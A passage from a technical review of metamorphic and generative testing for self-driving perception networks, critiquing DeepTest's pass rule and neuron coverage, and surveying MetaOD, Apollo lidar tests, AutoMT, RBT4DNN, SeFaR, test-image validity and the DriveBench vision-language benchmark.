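Raising coverage does not necessarily help to find steering errors. As evidence that coverage is worth raising, Tian and colleagues report that it varies with the steering angle. The rank correlation was strong for Epoch, at 0.78, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. With so many images, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, and none of these figures measures errors. Tian and colleagues also compare the coverage of the greedy search with that of single changes, but they do not test whether the search finds more failures than an equal number of randomly combined changes, which is what a tester would need to know.

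### The pass rule

The simplest rule would require the steering angle to stay exactly the same after the change. That would produce a false alarm whenever the angle moved by a tenth of a degree. Tian and colleagues instead count an image as a pass if

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle for the seed image and $\theta_t$ is the network's angle for the altered image. $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the rule is.

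This rule, which the paper calls a metamorphic relation, is closer to an ordinary accuracy test on altered images. It keeps the seed image's label and assumes that the label is still right. It is not a metamorphic relation in the strict sense, because it needs labels and never uses the network's output for the seed image. Nobody had to label the images by hand here, because the car recorded the driver's steering, but a tester with unlabelled images could not use the rule.

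Comparing a network's output on the altered image with the human's steering can give a different result from comparing the network's two outputs with each other. Suppose the human steered straight ahead and the tolerance is 8 degrees. Under the first rule, a network that steers 6 degrees left on the original image and 6 degrees right on a rainy copy passes, although its output changed by 12 degrees. A network that steers 7 degrees right on the original and 9 degrees right on the rainy copy fails, although its output changed by only 2 degrees. Comparing the two outputs, with the same tolerance, would reverse both results.

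The tolerance also grows with the network's own error, so a less accurate network gets an easier test.

### The tolerance in degrees

Most of the paper's headline counts use $\lambda = 5$. Converting that to an angle requires knowing the units of the reported errors, which differ between the paper and its code. The paper gives mean squared errors of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. But in the group's released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the error function takes a square root and prints the result as "mse". The code also uses the steering wheel angle from the car's log without dividing it by 25, and logs of this type normally use radians. Udacity ranked its contest by root mean squared error, and the winning entry scored about 0.05. The paper's figures are therefore very probably root mean squared errors in radians.

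On that reading, Chauffeur's mean squared error is 0.06² = 0.0036, and the largest error that passes is

$$\sqrt{5 \times 0.0036} \approx 0.134 \text{ radians} \approx 7.7^\circ.$$

It is less clear that Tian and colleagues squared the printed figures before putting them into the rule. A filter they apply to the results uses margins of 0.01 to 0.05, which make sense beside an error of 0.06 but would swamp one of 0.0036. If they used the figures unsquared, the tolerance was about four times as wide for Chauffeur:

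| Reading of the reported errors | Chauffeur | Rambo | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error in radians, squared before use | 7.7° | 6.4° | 12.8° |
| Root mean squared error in radians, used unsquared | 31.4° | 28.6° | 40.5° |
| Mean squared error on the paper's own scale | 13.7° | 12.5° | 17.7° |

The angles in the first two rows are steering-wheel angles, and the front wheels of a typical car turn about a fifteenth as far. At 50 km/h, an error of 7.7 degrees held for two seconds would move the car just over a metre sideways, while an error of 31 degrees would move it about five metres. So even under the strictest reading, a pass does not show that the error was safe. A single bad frame may do no harm if the network corrects itself on the next one, but checking this requires a test in which the car moves.

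### What DeepTest found

At $\lambda = 5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the totals for fog and rain, but its tables agree on the figures above.)

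Nearly two thirds of all the failures came from Rambo in fog, even though Rambo had the lowest error of the three networks on ordinary images. One possible cause is that Rambo works from differences between frames, which fog makes fainter, but Tian and colleagues did not test this. Rambo rarely failed in rain, while Chauffeur failed more often in rain than in fog, so a single score for "bad weather" would have hidden these differences.

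The totals are a poor basis for ranking the networks. Epoch has the fewest failures partly because its tolerance is twice as wide as Rambo's. The totals are also counts rather than rates. Because neighbouring frames of a video look alike, thousands of failures may come from a few stretches of road.

### Missed failures and false alarms

The choice of $\lambda$ trades one kind of mistake for another. A small $\lambda$ produces false alarms, because the network's answer may differ from the human's and still be safe. A large one lets real errors pass. The counts depend heavily on it:

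| $\lambda$ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 makes the allowed angle about three times as wide. Almost every failure under simple changes then disappears, but nearly a third of those in fog remain. The fog failures are therefore mostly large errors, and they are much better evidence of a fault than the thousands of small ones that appear only at $\lambda = 1$. Tian and colleagues published the whole table, which is more informative than any single row.

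A simple change such as a strong rotation or shift may alter the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues therefore drop any change, at a given strength, if the network's average error on the altered images differs from its error on the originals by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. The counts for simple changes above use $\varepsilon = 0.03$. At $\lambda = 5$, the count would be 95 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 641 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

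This filter removes false alarms, but it can also remove the worst faults. If a network steers badly on nearly every image tilted by 6 degrees, its average error rises and the filter drops that tilt from the results, whereas failures on only a few tilted images remain. The table has no rotation failures for Chauffeur or Rambo, which could mean that both handle rotation well or that the filter excluded the rotations they handle badly. A limit based on human performance, like those in the previous section, would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the network's performance.

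Tian and colleagues then checked the reported failures by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share was about 8% for simple changes, 6% for the greedy search, 3% for rain and below 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective. It also covered only reported failures, so it doesn't estimate how many real failures the rule missed. For example, 5,392 of the rain images that fail at $\lambda = 1$ pass at $\lambda = 5$, and nobody checked how many of those show a real mistake.

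The 2% figure may be too low. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest, many of the resulting images were completely white, so nobody could steer from them, yet they still carried the original steering label. The greedy search keeps altering images that it has already altered, and repeated increases in brightness or contrast would turn them white. These may not be the images that Tian and colleagues checked. Testers can easily guard against white images by discarding any picture in which a person can no longer make out the road.

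### Retraining on altered images

Failed tests are more useful if they help to repair the network. Tian and colleagues tried this with Epoch. They made foggy and rainy copies of one recorded drive, added a random 66% of them to the training data, and tested the retrained network on the rest:

| Error of the network | Foggy images | Rainy images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
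| After retraining | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

If these are again root mean squared errors in radians, the typical error in fog fell from about 10 degrees to 6. Performance on clear images did not suffer. But the training and test images came from the same drive and used the same Photoshop filters. Randomly splitting a video puts almost identical frames in both sets, so some of the gain may come from training on that stretch of road. Real fog on another road would be a better test. The added images were also chosen at random rather than from those the model had failed on, so the experiment does not show that DeepTest's failures are especially useful for training.

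Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, ran a similar experiment on handwritten digits, with image changes inspired by DeepTest. Their network got 99.3% of ordinary digits right but only 57% at the strongest rotation setting. Training with the same rotations raised accuracy on the rotated digits to 98.5%. However, a network trained only on strongly zoomed digits got just 17% of ordinary digits right. A developer who retrains on altered images should therefore include ordinary images too and repeat the old tests afterwards.

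### The case against neuron coverage

DeepTest's pass rule works with any set of altered images, however the tester chose them. Critics have mostly attacked the method of choosing.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest study. They modified two standard pixel attacks to reward more even activity within a layer, which raises coverage. They used these attacks to make 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from Udacity images. They then correlated coverage with the attack success rate for every combination of network, attack and one of four thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also usually went with less natural images. Raising coverage could unbalance the test set too. In one set with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the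 network to label 45% of the images as an 8, apparently because images of an 8 activate the most neurons.

The first result follows partly from the experiment's design. The attack and the coverage term compete for the same small pixel changes, so putting more weight on coverage leaves less room for the attack. Average attack success fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the most. This doesn't show that coverage is a bad guide for choosing among changes such as rotation and rain. The stronger evidence against DeepTest is that Harel-Canada and colleagues also analysed images from its public code and again found no strong positive link between coverage and failures.

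Other studies point the same way. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found what its title states. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that when a high-coverage test set finds many faults, the reason is more likely that the search targeted errors than that coverage was high. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, and the tool was less effective than a standard gradient attack.

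Harel-Canada and colleagues give a simple example of what may be going wrong. Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single picture with both covers both neurons, so a test set with only that picture has full coverage, even though it contains no stop sign on an empty road and no vehicle without a sign. The problem is worse in real networks because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. They illustrate this with a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

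### Replies, and what testers use now

Some researchers have responded by refining the measure. DeepGauge divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Surprise adequacy* measures how far the network's internal response to a test image differs from its responses to the training images. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) estimate which neurons matter most and use them to judge how varied a test set is.

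Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure from 2023, drops the threshold and records how widely the neurons' outputs vary, alone and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can then lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC ignores any test that lowers the score to prevent this, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the score varied by up to 10%.

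Kim and colleagues also defend coverage by arguing that a test set that finds more faults need not have higher coverage, though people often assume it should. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a crash covers less of the program than a thorough set of tests that all pass. Coverage is meant to show what the tests have exercised. This is a fair point, but it also means that a high coverage score doesn't indicate how many faults the tests will find, and driving developers mostly want to know about faults.

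Researchers still study coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) applies several such measures to image networks and separates a neuron's main range of activity from its extremes. There are now alternatives that judge a test set more directly:

- **Seeded faults.** Testers make copies of a network with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong training setting, and count how many copies the test set exposes. In a trial by Kim and colleagues with 101 faulty copies, an ordinary test set exposed 44. A set with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers exposed 46, although the inventors of NLC had assumed it would be weaker. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by real or seeded faults like these.
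- **Coverage of the inputs.** A second network learns a short list of features that describe the images, and testers count how many combinations of those features the test set contains. This does not require access to the tested network's internals. Kim and colleagues describe its link with fault detection as strong.
- **Traffic rules and road conditions.** AutoMT, which the first section described, starts from the rules of the road.

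Neuron coverage may still help testers produce varied images for a driving network with little effort, but the evidence does not support using it to decide when to stop testing. A list of road conditions, with enough images of each, is easier to justify for that purpose because an engineer can see what is missing.

### How this differs from an attack

DeepTest looks for a varied set of errors under conditions that can really occur. An adversarial attack instead adds the smallest possible noise that forces a wrong answer, which Tian and colleagues regard as one class of error.

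DeepTest does test different conditions from an attack, at least for the weaker changes. An attack within a small pixel budget would never include fog thick enough to cause errors in Rambo. DeepTest's search method is more of a drawback. An attack searches for errors directly, whereas DeepTest searches for new neuron activity and then checks whether an error comes with it. Its results are therefore not worst cases, even among its own nine changes.

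A tester could combine the two approaches by restricting DeepTest's changes to realistic strengths and searching for the version that moves the steering angle most. For single changes, the tester can simply try every version. Tian and colleagues ran all 70 altered versions of 1,000 images through each network, so their outputs could have shown how many images had at least one version on which the network failed. This is the worst-case error over natural changes described in the first section, and a developer could compare it with the error under a pixel attack on the same images.

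## Tests that change the contents of the road scene

DeepTest's fog and rain filters alter the whole picture but leave the same cars, people and signs in it. Other tests add, remove or replace objects. These tests can check expectations that a filter cannot, such as that a car should slow down when a red light appears ahead. They can also go wrong in more ways, because a program has to draw the new object convincingly and the tester has to know how it should affect the output.

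### Pasting an object into a photograph

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a tool called MetaOD. It pastes one extra object into a photograph and checks whether an object detector still finds everything else. It works in three stages:

1. A segmentation network outlines the objects in a collection of photographs, and MetaOD cuts them out. It discards the smallest 90% of each category, because small cut-outs are often blurred or incomplete.
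2. For each category in the background photograph, MetaOD picks a cut-out of the same category that resembles the objects already there. It resizes the cut-out to their average size but doesn't rotate or blur it.
3. MetaOD places the cut-out near an existing object without overlapping any of them. If the detector then makes an error, MetaOD moves the cut-out towards the centre of the group and keeps any new position that still causes an error.

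Wang and Su tested the placement rule by pasting a bird into 50 photographs. The bird caused errors in 17% of the resulting images when it was placed near an existing object and in 10% when it was placed at random.

Let $D(i)$ be the objects the detector reports in the original image $i$, and $D(i')$ those it reports after MetaOD adds an object $o$. The metamorphic relation is

$$D(i') \setminus \{o\} = D(i).$$

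A detector's boxes may shift slightly when an object is pasted into the image, so MetaOD counts two boxes as the same if they overlap enough. It ignores whether the detector finds the pasted object, since the detector might miss it only because its edges look unnatural. MetaOD can therefore show that adding a pedestrian makes a detector stop detecting another object, but not that the detector overlooks the added pedestrian.

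Wang and Su tested four commercial services and four networks published with Google's TensorFlow software, using 500 everyday photographs as backgrounds. They report that 38,345 of 292,206 images broke the relation, or 13%. This is somewhat too high, because the totals only add up if they counted images with a moved cut-out when the detector failed and left them out when it passed. The right-hand column below leaves out all the moved cut-outs:

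| Detector | Reported failure rate | Rate for first placements |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Google AutoML Vision | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| IBM Vision | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| SSD MobileNet | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| SSD Inception | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Faster R-CNN Inception ResNet | 14.0% | 10.7% |

About one image in ten still fails, and some of the failures would matter on the road. After MetaOD added a vehicle to one traffic scene, the detector stopped reporting a cyclist and several cars. Wang and Su checked about 800 images by hand, and in every case the detector had either missed an object or reported one that was not there.

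The relation treats the output on the original photograph as correct. If a detector mistakes a bush for a dog in the original but not in the altered copy, the test reports a failure. It also reports a failure if the detector's confidence in a distant car drops from just above the reporting threshold to just below it. The failure rates therefore measure how often the output changes, and a change does not always mean the output on the altered copy is wrong.

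Wang and Su also tried to repair a detector. They trained SSD MobileNet on 900 driving photographs and then continued training it in three ways. It scored 9.3 out of 100 after more training on the same photographs, 10.5 with 900 failure-causing images added, and 8.6 with 900 unselected MetaOD images added. The DeepTest retraining experiment had no such comparison, so this is better evidence that the failures themselves are useful. But the evaluation used only 100 photographs, and all three scores are very low. The altered images also kept their backgrounds' labels, so the pasted objects were apparently unlabelled, which would train the detector to ignore them.

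### Stray points in a laser scan

A similar relation works for laser scanners. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested the laser-based obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo uses a detailed map to work out a *region of interest*, the road and junction area where the car can drive. It is supposed to discard all laser points outside this region before a neural network detects obstacles among the rest.

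Zhou and Sun took recorded scans and scattered a few extra points at random outside the region, as dust or sensor noise might. If $O$ is the set of obstacles Apollo finds in the original scan and $O'$ the set it finds in the altered one, then

$$O \subseteq O'.$$

In practice they checked only whether the number of obstacles had fallen. This misses any case in which one obstacle disappears and a false one appears, so the true number of violations may be higher. They compared 1,000 pairs of scans for each number of added points:

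| Points added | Pairs in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A scan normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition is below 1%. In one scan, adding ten points made a pedestrian on the road disappear from the output. In another, adding 1,000 points made three cars disappear. The points were not chosen to cause failures, and a search for the worst positions would probably have found more.

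This relation is less open to dispute than most for driving because it follows from Apollo's own specification rather than from someone's view of how a car should react. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested training the network on altered data.

The percentages do not show how often a car would overlook an obstacle, because Zhou and Sun tested single scans and left out the component that tracks obstacles over time. That component might keep track of a pedestrian who is missed in one scan.

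Adding a whole vehicle to a laser scan takes more care than adding stray points. In *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulate each laser beam, so the new vehicle produces points only on the surfaces that the beams reach. They also delete the background points that the vehicle would hide. The vehicle must stand on the road and not collide with anything. The cars in these tests share their scans but view the scene from different places, so they repeat the simulation for each car's viewpoint.

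### From a traffic rule to a pass or fail

A detector test does not check how the car should drive, but traffic rules often state this directly. *AutoMT* starts from 38 German and 72 Californian rules that people selected from the official rulebooks. One rule requires drivers facing a steady red light to stop before they enter a crosswalk or intersection. AutoMT turns it into a test as follows:

1. Three language models each rewrite the rule as a road type, a change to the scene and an expected response. Here, the car is approaching an intersection, AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside, and the car should slow down.
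2. A language model answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether it agrees with the original rule. AutoMT keeps the version with the best score.
3. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes the weather, road type and nearby objects in a driving clip. AutoMT combines this with the car's recorded speed and steering and looks for a relation that fits. The red-light relation fits a clip of a car nearing a junction but not one filmed on a motorway.
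4. A *diffusion model*, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, paints the red light into a selected area of the image. A video model then turns the edited image into a short clip.
5. The driving network predicts a speed for both clips. It passes if its median speed on the new clip is lower by more than a margin based on how much the tested networks' predictions vary.

Suppose the network predicts 10 metres per second on the original clip and the margin is 0.5. It passes if it predicts 8 on the new clip and fails if it predicts 9.8.

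This directional test is less strict than the traffic rule, which requires a stop. AutoMT can only check whether a network slows down, turns left, turns right or keeps going as before. In one case, a network passed the test by slowing down for an added red light, although drivers who watched the clip said it should have stopped.

Three specialists in metamorphic testing judged how well the relations matched the rules. About 93% of their ratings for the German relations and 94% for the Californian ones were "agree" or "strongly agree". One objection was that a relation required a car to slow down at a 50 km/h sign, when the car might already be driving below that speed. Another was that a relation required a car to "keep current speed" at a green light, which would leave a stationary car waiting. The matching in step 3 is meant to avoid such cases by choosing clips in which the relation makes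 sense.

### What AutoMT found

The experiments used 384 one-second clips and six networks that predict both steering and speed. One was Epoch, which Tian and colleagues had tested with DeepTest. The paper compared AutoMT with three alternatives: relations written by a language model given no rules, relations written by one given the rules but no required format, and nine relations written by people. An automatic check counted a new scene as valid if the road type was unchanged, the relation made sense and the requested change was visible.

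| Method | Valid scenes, Germany | Valid scenes, California | Violations across the six networks, Germany | Violations across the six networks, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 41% | 48% | 9–28% | 12–22% |
| Language model without rules | 36% | 32% | 9–13% | 6–12% |
| Language model with rules, free form | 32% | 20% | 4–16% | 4–9% |
| Nine hand-written relations | 50% | 39% | 5–16% | 9–16% |

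More than half of AutoMT's scenes were invalid, mostly because the requested change did not appear in the image. The free-form models did worse, partly because their outputs specified elaborate edits that the image tools could not make. The hand-written relations produced about as many valid scenes as AutoMT but covered only nine kinds of change, compared with AutoMT's 46.

AutoMT reported the highest violation rate for all six networks in both places. This is not enough to show that it is the better test, because badly drawn scenes and unreasonable relations also produce violations. *AutoMT* therefore asked 15 licensed drivers to watch 118 pairs of clips and say whether the network's response was reasonable:

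| | Drivers judged the response unreasonable | Drivers judged it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Test reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Test reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers and the test agreed in 66% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. A third of the reported violations were false alarms according to the drivers, and the test missed about two fifths of the responses they considered unreasonable. In one false alarm, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers thought was safe. The drivers also often disagreed with each other, which explains some of the mismatch. DeepTest's much lower false-alarm rate is not comparable, because Tian and colleagues judged those failures themselves.

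### Comparing warnings with simulated crashes

Crashes are a more reliable standard than opinions. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) used driving-simulator recordings that included 196 crashes. They altered the background, added snow or narrowed the lane with a diffusion model, and treated a large change in the network's output as a warning.

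The snow version worked best. It warned of 141 of the 196 crashes and gave false warnings in 72 of 480 normal cases, so 66% of its warnings were right. DeepRoad, an earlier testing tool, warned of only 44 crashes, and 15% of its warnings were right.

However, the DeepRoad results cover 3,901 normal cases. If the snow version gave false warnings at the same rate in that many cases, it would give about 585, and only about 19% of its warnings would be right because crashes would be so much rarer than normal cases. It would still detect far more of the crashes, but it would lose most of its advantage in the reliability of warnings.

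### Generating scenes from written requirements

AutoMT can edit only situations that resemble existing footage. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead generates whole images from a written requirement. One requirement is that the network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane.

The rule against accelerating when very close to the vehicle ahead comes from a Virginia law against following too closely, but is deliberately weaker. It applies only at very short distances and does not require braking. A genuine violation of the rule would therefore also break the law, but a network that passes the test could still break the law in other situations.

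Mozumder and colleagues test driving networks against requirements, each of which specifies a condition on the road scene and the outputs that are acceptable when it holds. They start with 10,885 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and use a program to label each image with terms such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane". For each requirement, they select the images that meet its condition and use them to adapt a general-purpose diffusion model, which then generates 1,000 new images per round. A driving network predicts steering and acceleration for each new image.

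Each image is a minimum functionality test, and its expected answer is right only if the generator has drawn what the requirement describes.

The driving network had few or no failures on four of the seven requirements. One of the other three required it to slow down for a red or yellow light. The failing images showed a red light far down the road, so the requirement was at fault. Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting it to lights within a set distance, such as 25 metres.

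The other requirement was that the network accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 of the failing images, and every one showed a vehicle within that distance, so the network was right not to accelerate and the generator had produced the wrong scene. They then adapted the generator again, leaving out training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and its image also showed a vehicle within 10 metres.

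The paper reports that false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests for every requirement. But a developer deciding whether to repair the network needs to know what share of the failures were false alarms. For the green-light requirement, false alarms made up 11.3% of tests but apparently accounted for every failure.

### Changing details that should not matter

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network still meets a requirement after an irrelevant detail changes. The tool, SeFaR, starts with 100 images on which the network behaves correctly. An image-editing model makes ten versions of each, for example by replacing the vehicle ahead with another in the same position.

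The tester arranges the possible changes in a tree. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into black, green, blue and so on. A vision-language model compares the failing images with their originals and describes what changed, and SeFaR tests the most common changes separately in the next round. SeFaR can also find features that were not in the original tree, such as the colour teal.

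With the requirement not to accelerate towards a close vehicle, the results were:

| Change to the vehicle ahead | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |

A list like this is more useful to a developer than an overall failure rate, because it suggests which training images to add. The list does not explain the failures, though. For example, the network may have linked the colour green with driving on because of green traffic lights, but the experiment did not test this.

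Changing the whole background had a much larger effect. The network then failed 64% of tests of the green-light requirement and 90% of tests of a requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane. Smaller changes caused fewer failures of the leftmost-lane requirement. The network failed 29% of those tests when the lighting changed, 27% when a traffic-light pole was added or altered, and 51% when both changes were made.

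The 90% figure probably overstates the danger. The network was trained in a single simulated town, so the failures may simply reflect unfamiliar surroundings. The requirement is also too strict. It forbids any steering to the left outside an intersection, so a network would fail for following a left-hand bend or making a tiny correction. A tolerance like DeepTest's and an exception for bends would make the test fairer.

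Some of the edited images may also no longer have met the requirement's condition. Automatic classifiers judged that 91% of the edited driving images still met it. The remaining 9% could explain only a small part of the 40% failure rate for green vehicles, but they could explain most of the 10.5% rate for trucks if they were concentrated among the failures. The green-light case in the 2025 experiment shows that such images can be concentrated there.

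### When a test image shows the wrong thing

A generated image can look artificial, or it can convincingly show the wrong thing. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, treat these as separate problems. They call an image *valid* if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An edited photograph of a dog may look very unrealistic and still be valid, because anyone can see the dog. *Label preservation* is the further requirement that the image still show what the tester started with.

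They asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators. Every image was one that a network had supposedly misclassified. The results for photographs of house numbers, all of which started as a 5, were:

| Generator | Valid images | Valid images that still showed a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% |
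| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's images usually looked like real house numbers, but 91% of the valid ones showed a different digit from the original. A network that read the new digit correctly would have counted as failing. Searching for failures makes this worse, because turning a 5 into a 1 is an easy way to change a network's answer.

Results varied widely between tasks. On larger everyday photographs, at least 83% of each generator's valid images kept their label, although that trial used only 20 images per generator. None of the three tasks involved driving, so the percentages do not apply to driving tests, but an edit to a road scene can also make its label wrong, for example by removing the pedestrian the network is supposed to detect.

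*DILLEMA* (2025) checked for such losses in 100 generated driving scenes. People judged that the road was preserved in 98.9% of them, vehicles in 100% and pedestrians in 84.6%. After exclusions for disagreement, the pedestrian figure represents two lost pedestrians in only 13 answers. That sample is too small for a dependable rate, but pedestrians are the most important objects to preserve in a driving test. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that diffusion models also sometimes ignored details in the instructions, such as the colour of a person's clothes.

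### Measuring realism

People often rate simulated and edited road images favourably. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people gave simulated road images an average naturalness score of 3.89, against 3.98 for real ones. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five people rated 250 edited driving images without knowing which were real. About 91% had median scores of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and physical plausibility, though real images scored slightly higher. The edited images had already passed the benchmark's checks, so the result is weak evidence about an unfiltered generator. AutoMT's clips received a lower average of 3.61 out of 5, with complaints about blur and about trees that vanished when the editor added pedestrians.

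An average rating does not show whether a particular failing image is a fair test. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) measures realism and label preservation separately, and records how often people are unsure whether the label was preserved. This set of measures is better because a well-rendered street with a missing pedestrian would still score well on realism.

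Automatic measures can be even less informative. Wang and Su judged MetaOD's images natural because the pattern of edges in each matched its background photograph by 98 to 99%, compared with less than 50% for two unrelated photographs. But an image with one pasted object shares most of its pixels with the background, so it would probably score almost as well if a car were pasted into the sky.

People may also call a scene unrealistic because it is unlikely. One of the drivers in *AutoMT* objected to a pedestrian on a road where people seldom walk, although a car should still slow down for one. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) make likelihood an adjustable part of the search. They start from recorded situations, change the contents of the scenes in the CARLA simulator,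 and penalise changes that stray too far from the originals. A stronger penalty steers the search towards failures that are more likely to occur in use, but leaves less room for rare events. Using a simulator also avoids most editing mistakes, because it draws the whole scene from a description.

### Filters and human checks

Many automatic filters detect images unlike the network's training data. A second network learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and the filter rejects any test image that this second network rebuilds badly. Riccio and Tonella found that two such filters agreed with people 78% of the time. The filters rejected many readable digits because the background was not completely black. They also accepted meaningless mixtures of shapes and textures because each small part resembled the training data. In driving tests, such a filter may discard the unusual scenes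 that the tester wants.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines 13 image measures, including visual information fidelity, which Hu and colleagues used to set limits based on human performance. It uses active learning, in which the program selects the images for people to label, so they label fewer. Combining measures may correct some of the mistakes of a single measure. However, a general image quality score still cannot show whether a vehicle is 9 or 11 metres away, so a requirement that depends on such a distance needs its own check.

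The most direct check is for people to inspect a random sample of the failures, which means looking at dozens of images instead of thousands. Mozumder and colleagues discovered this way that their green-light failures were false alarms. Even if a sample of 30 failures includes no false alarms, false alarms could still make up almost 10% of all failures, at the usual 95% confidence level. People should also inspect some of the passes, because AutoMT passed many responses that drivers considered unreasonable.

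## Driving questions put to vision-language models with damaged or missing images

AutoMT writes driving tests using *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and answer in text. Developers also want to use such models in the car to describe the road, explain a decision or plan a path. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model in which one network turns each camera image into *tokens*, the small units that a language model processes. The language model combines these with a question and writes its answer one token at a time. To plan a path, another network uses the language model's internal results to produce 50 positions for the car over the next five seconds.

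A language model is trained on so much text that it can often produce a sensible answer about what a driver should do without using the camera image. For example, "Keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians" is reasonable advice on almost any street. A tester therefore has to check both whether the answer is right and whether it depends on the image.

### DriveBench

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark called DriveBench for this purpose. They took 200 moments from DriveLM, a collection of street scenes with questions and answers, and chose them so that no single answer was too common. The 1,261 questions cover four tasks:

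- **Perception:** what is around the car, and how a given object is moving.
- **Prediction:** what the objects will do next.
- **Planning:** which actions would be safe or dangerous.
- **Behaviour:** how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go.

Some questions are multiple-choice and others need a free-text answer. Xie and colleagues put them to 12 models: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models trained for driving. The models received the original images, 15 kinds of damaged image and completely black images. The damage included weather and darkness, water or an obstacle on the lens, failed cameras, blur, and errors in sending or compressing the video.

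GPT-3.5 marked the answers out of 100. GPT-4o's marks hardly depended on the images:

| Task | Original images | Damaged images (average) | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

People did worse when the images were damaged. Their behaviour score, for example, fell from 69.5 to 54.1.

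The multiple-choice questions give a cleaner comparison, because nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. These are the accuracies on the perception questions, where guessing would give about 33%:

| Model | Original images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
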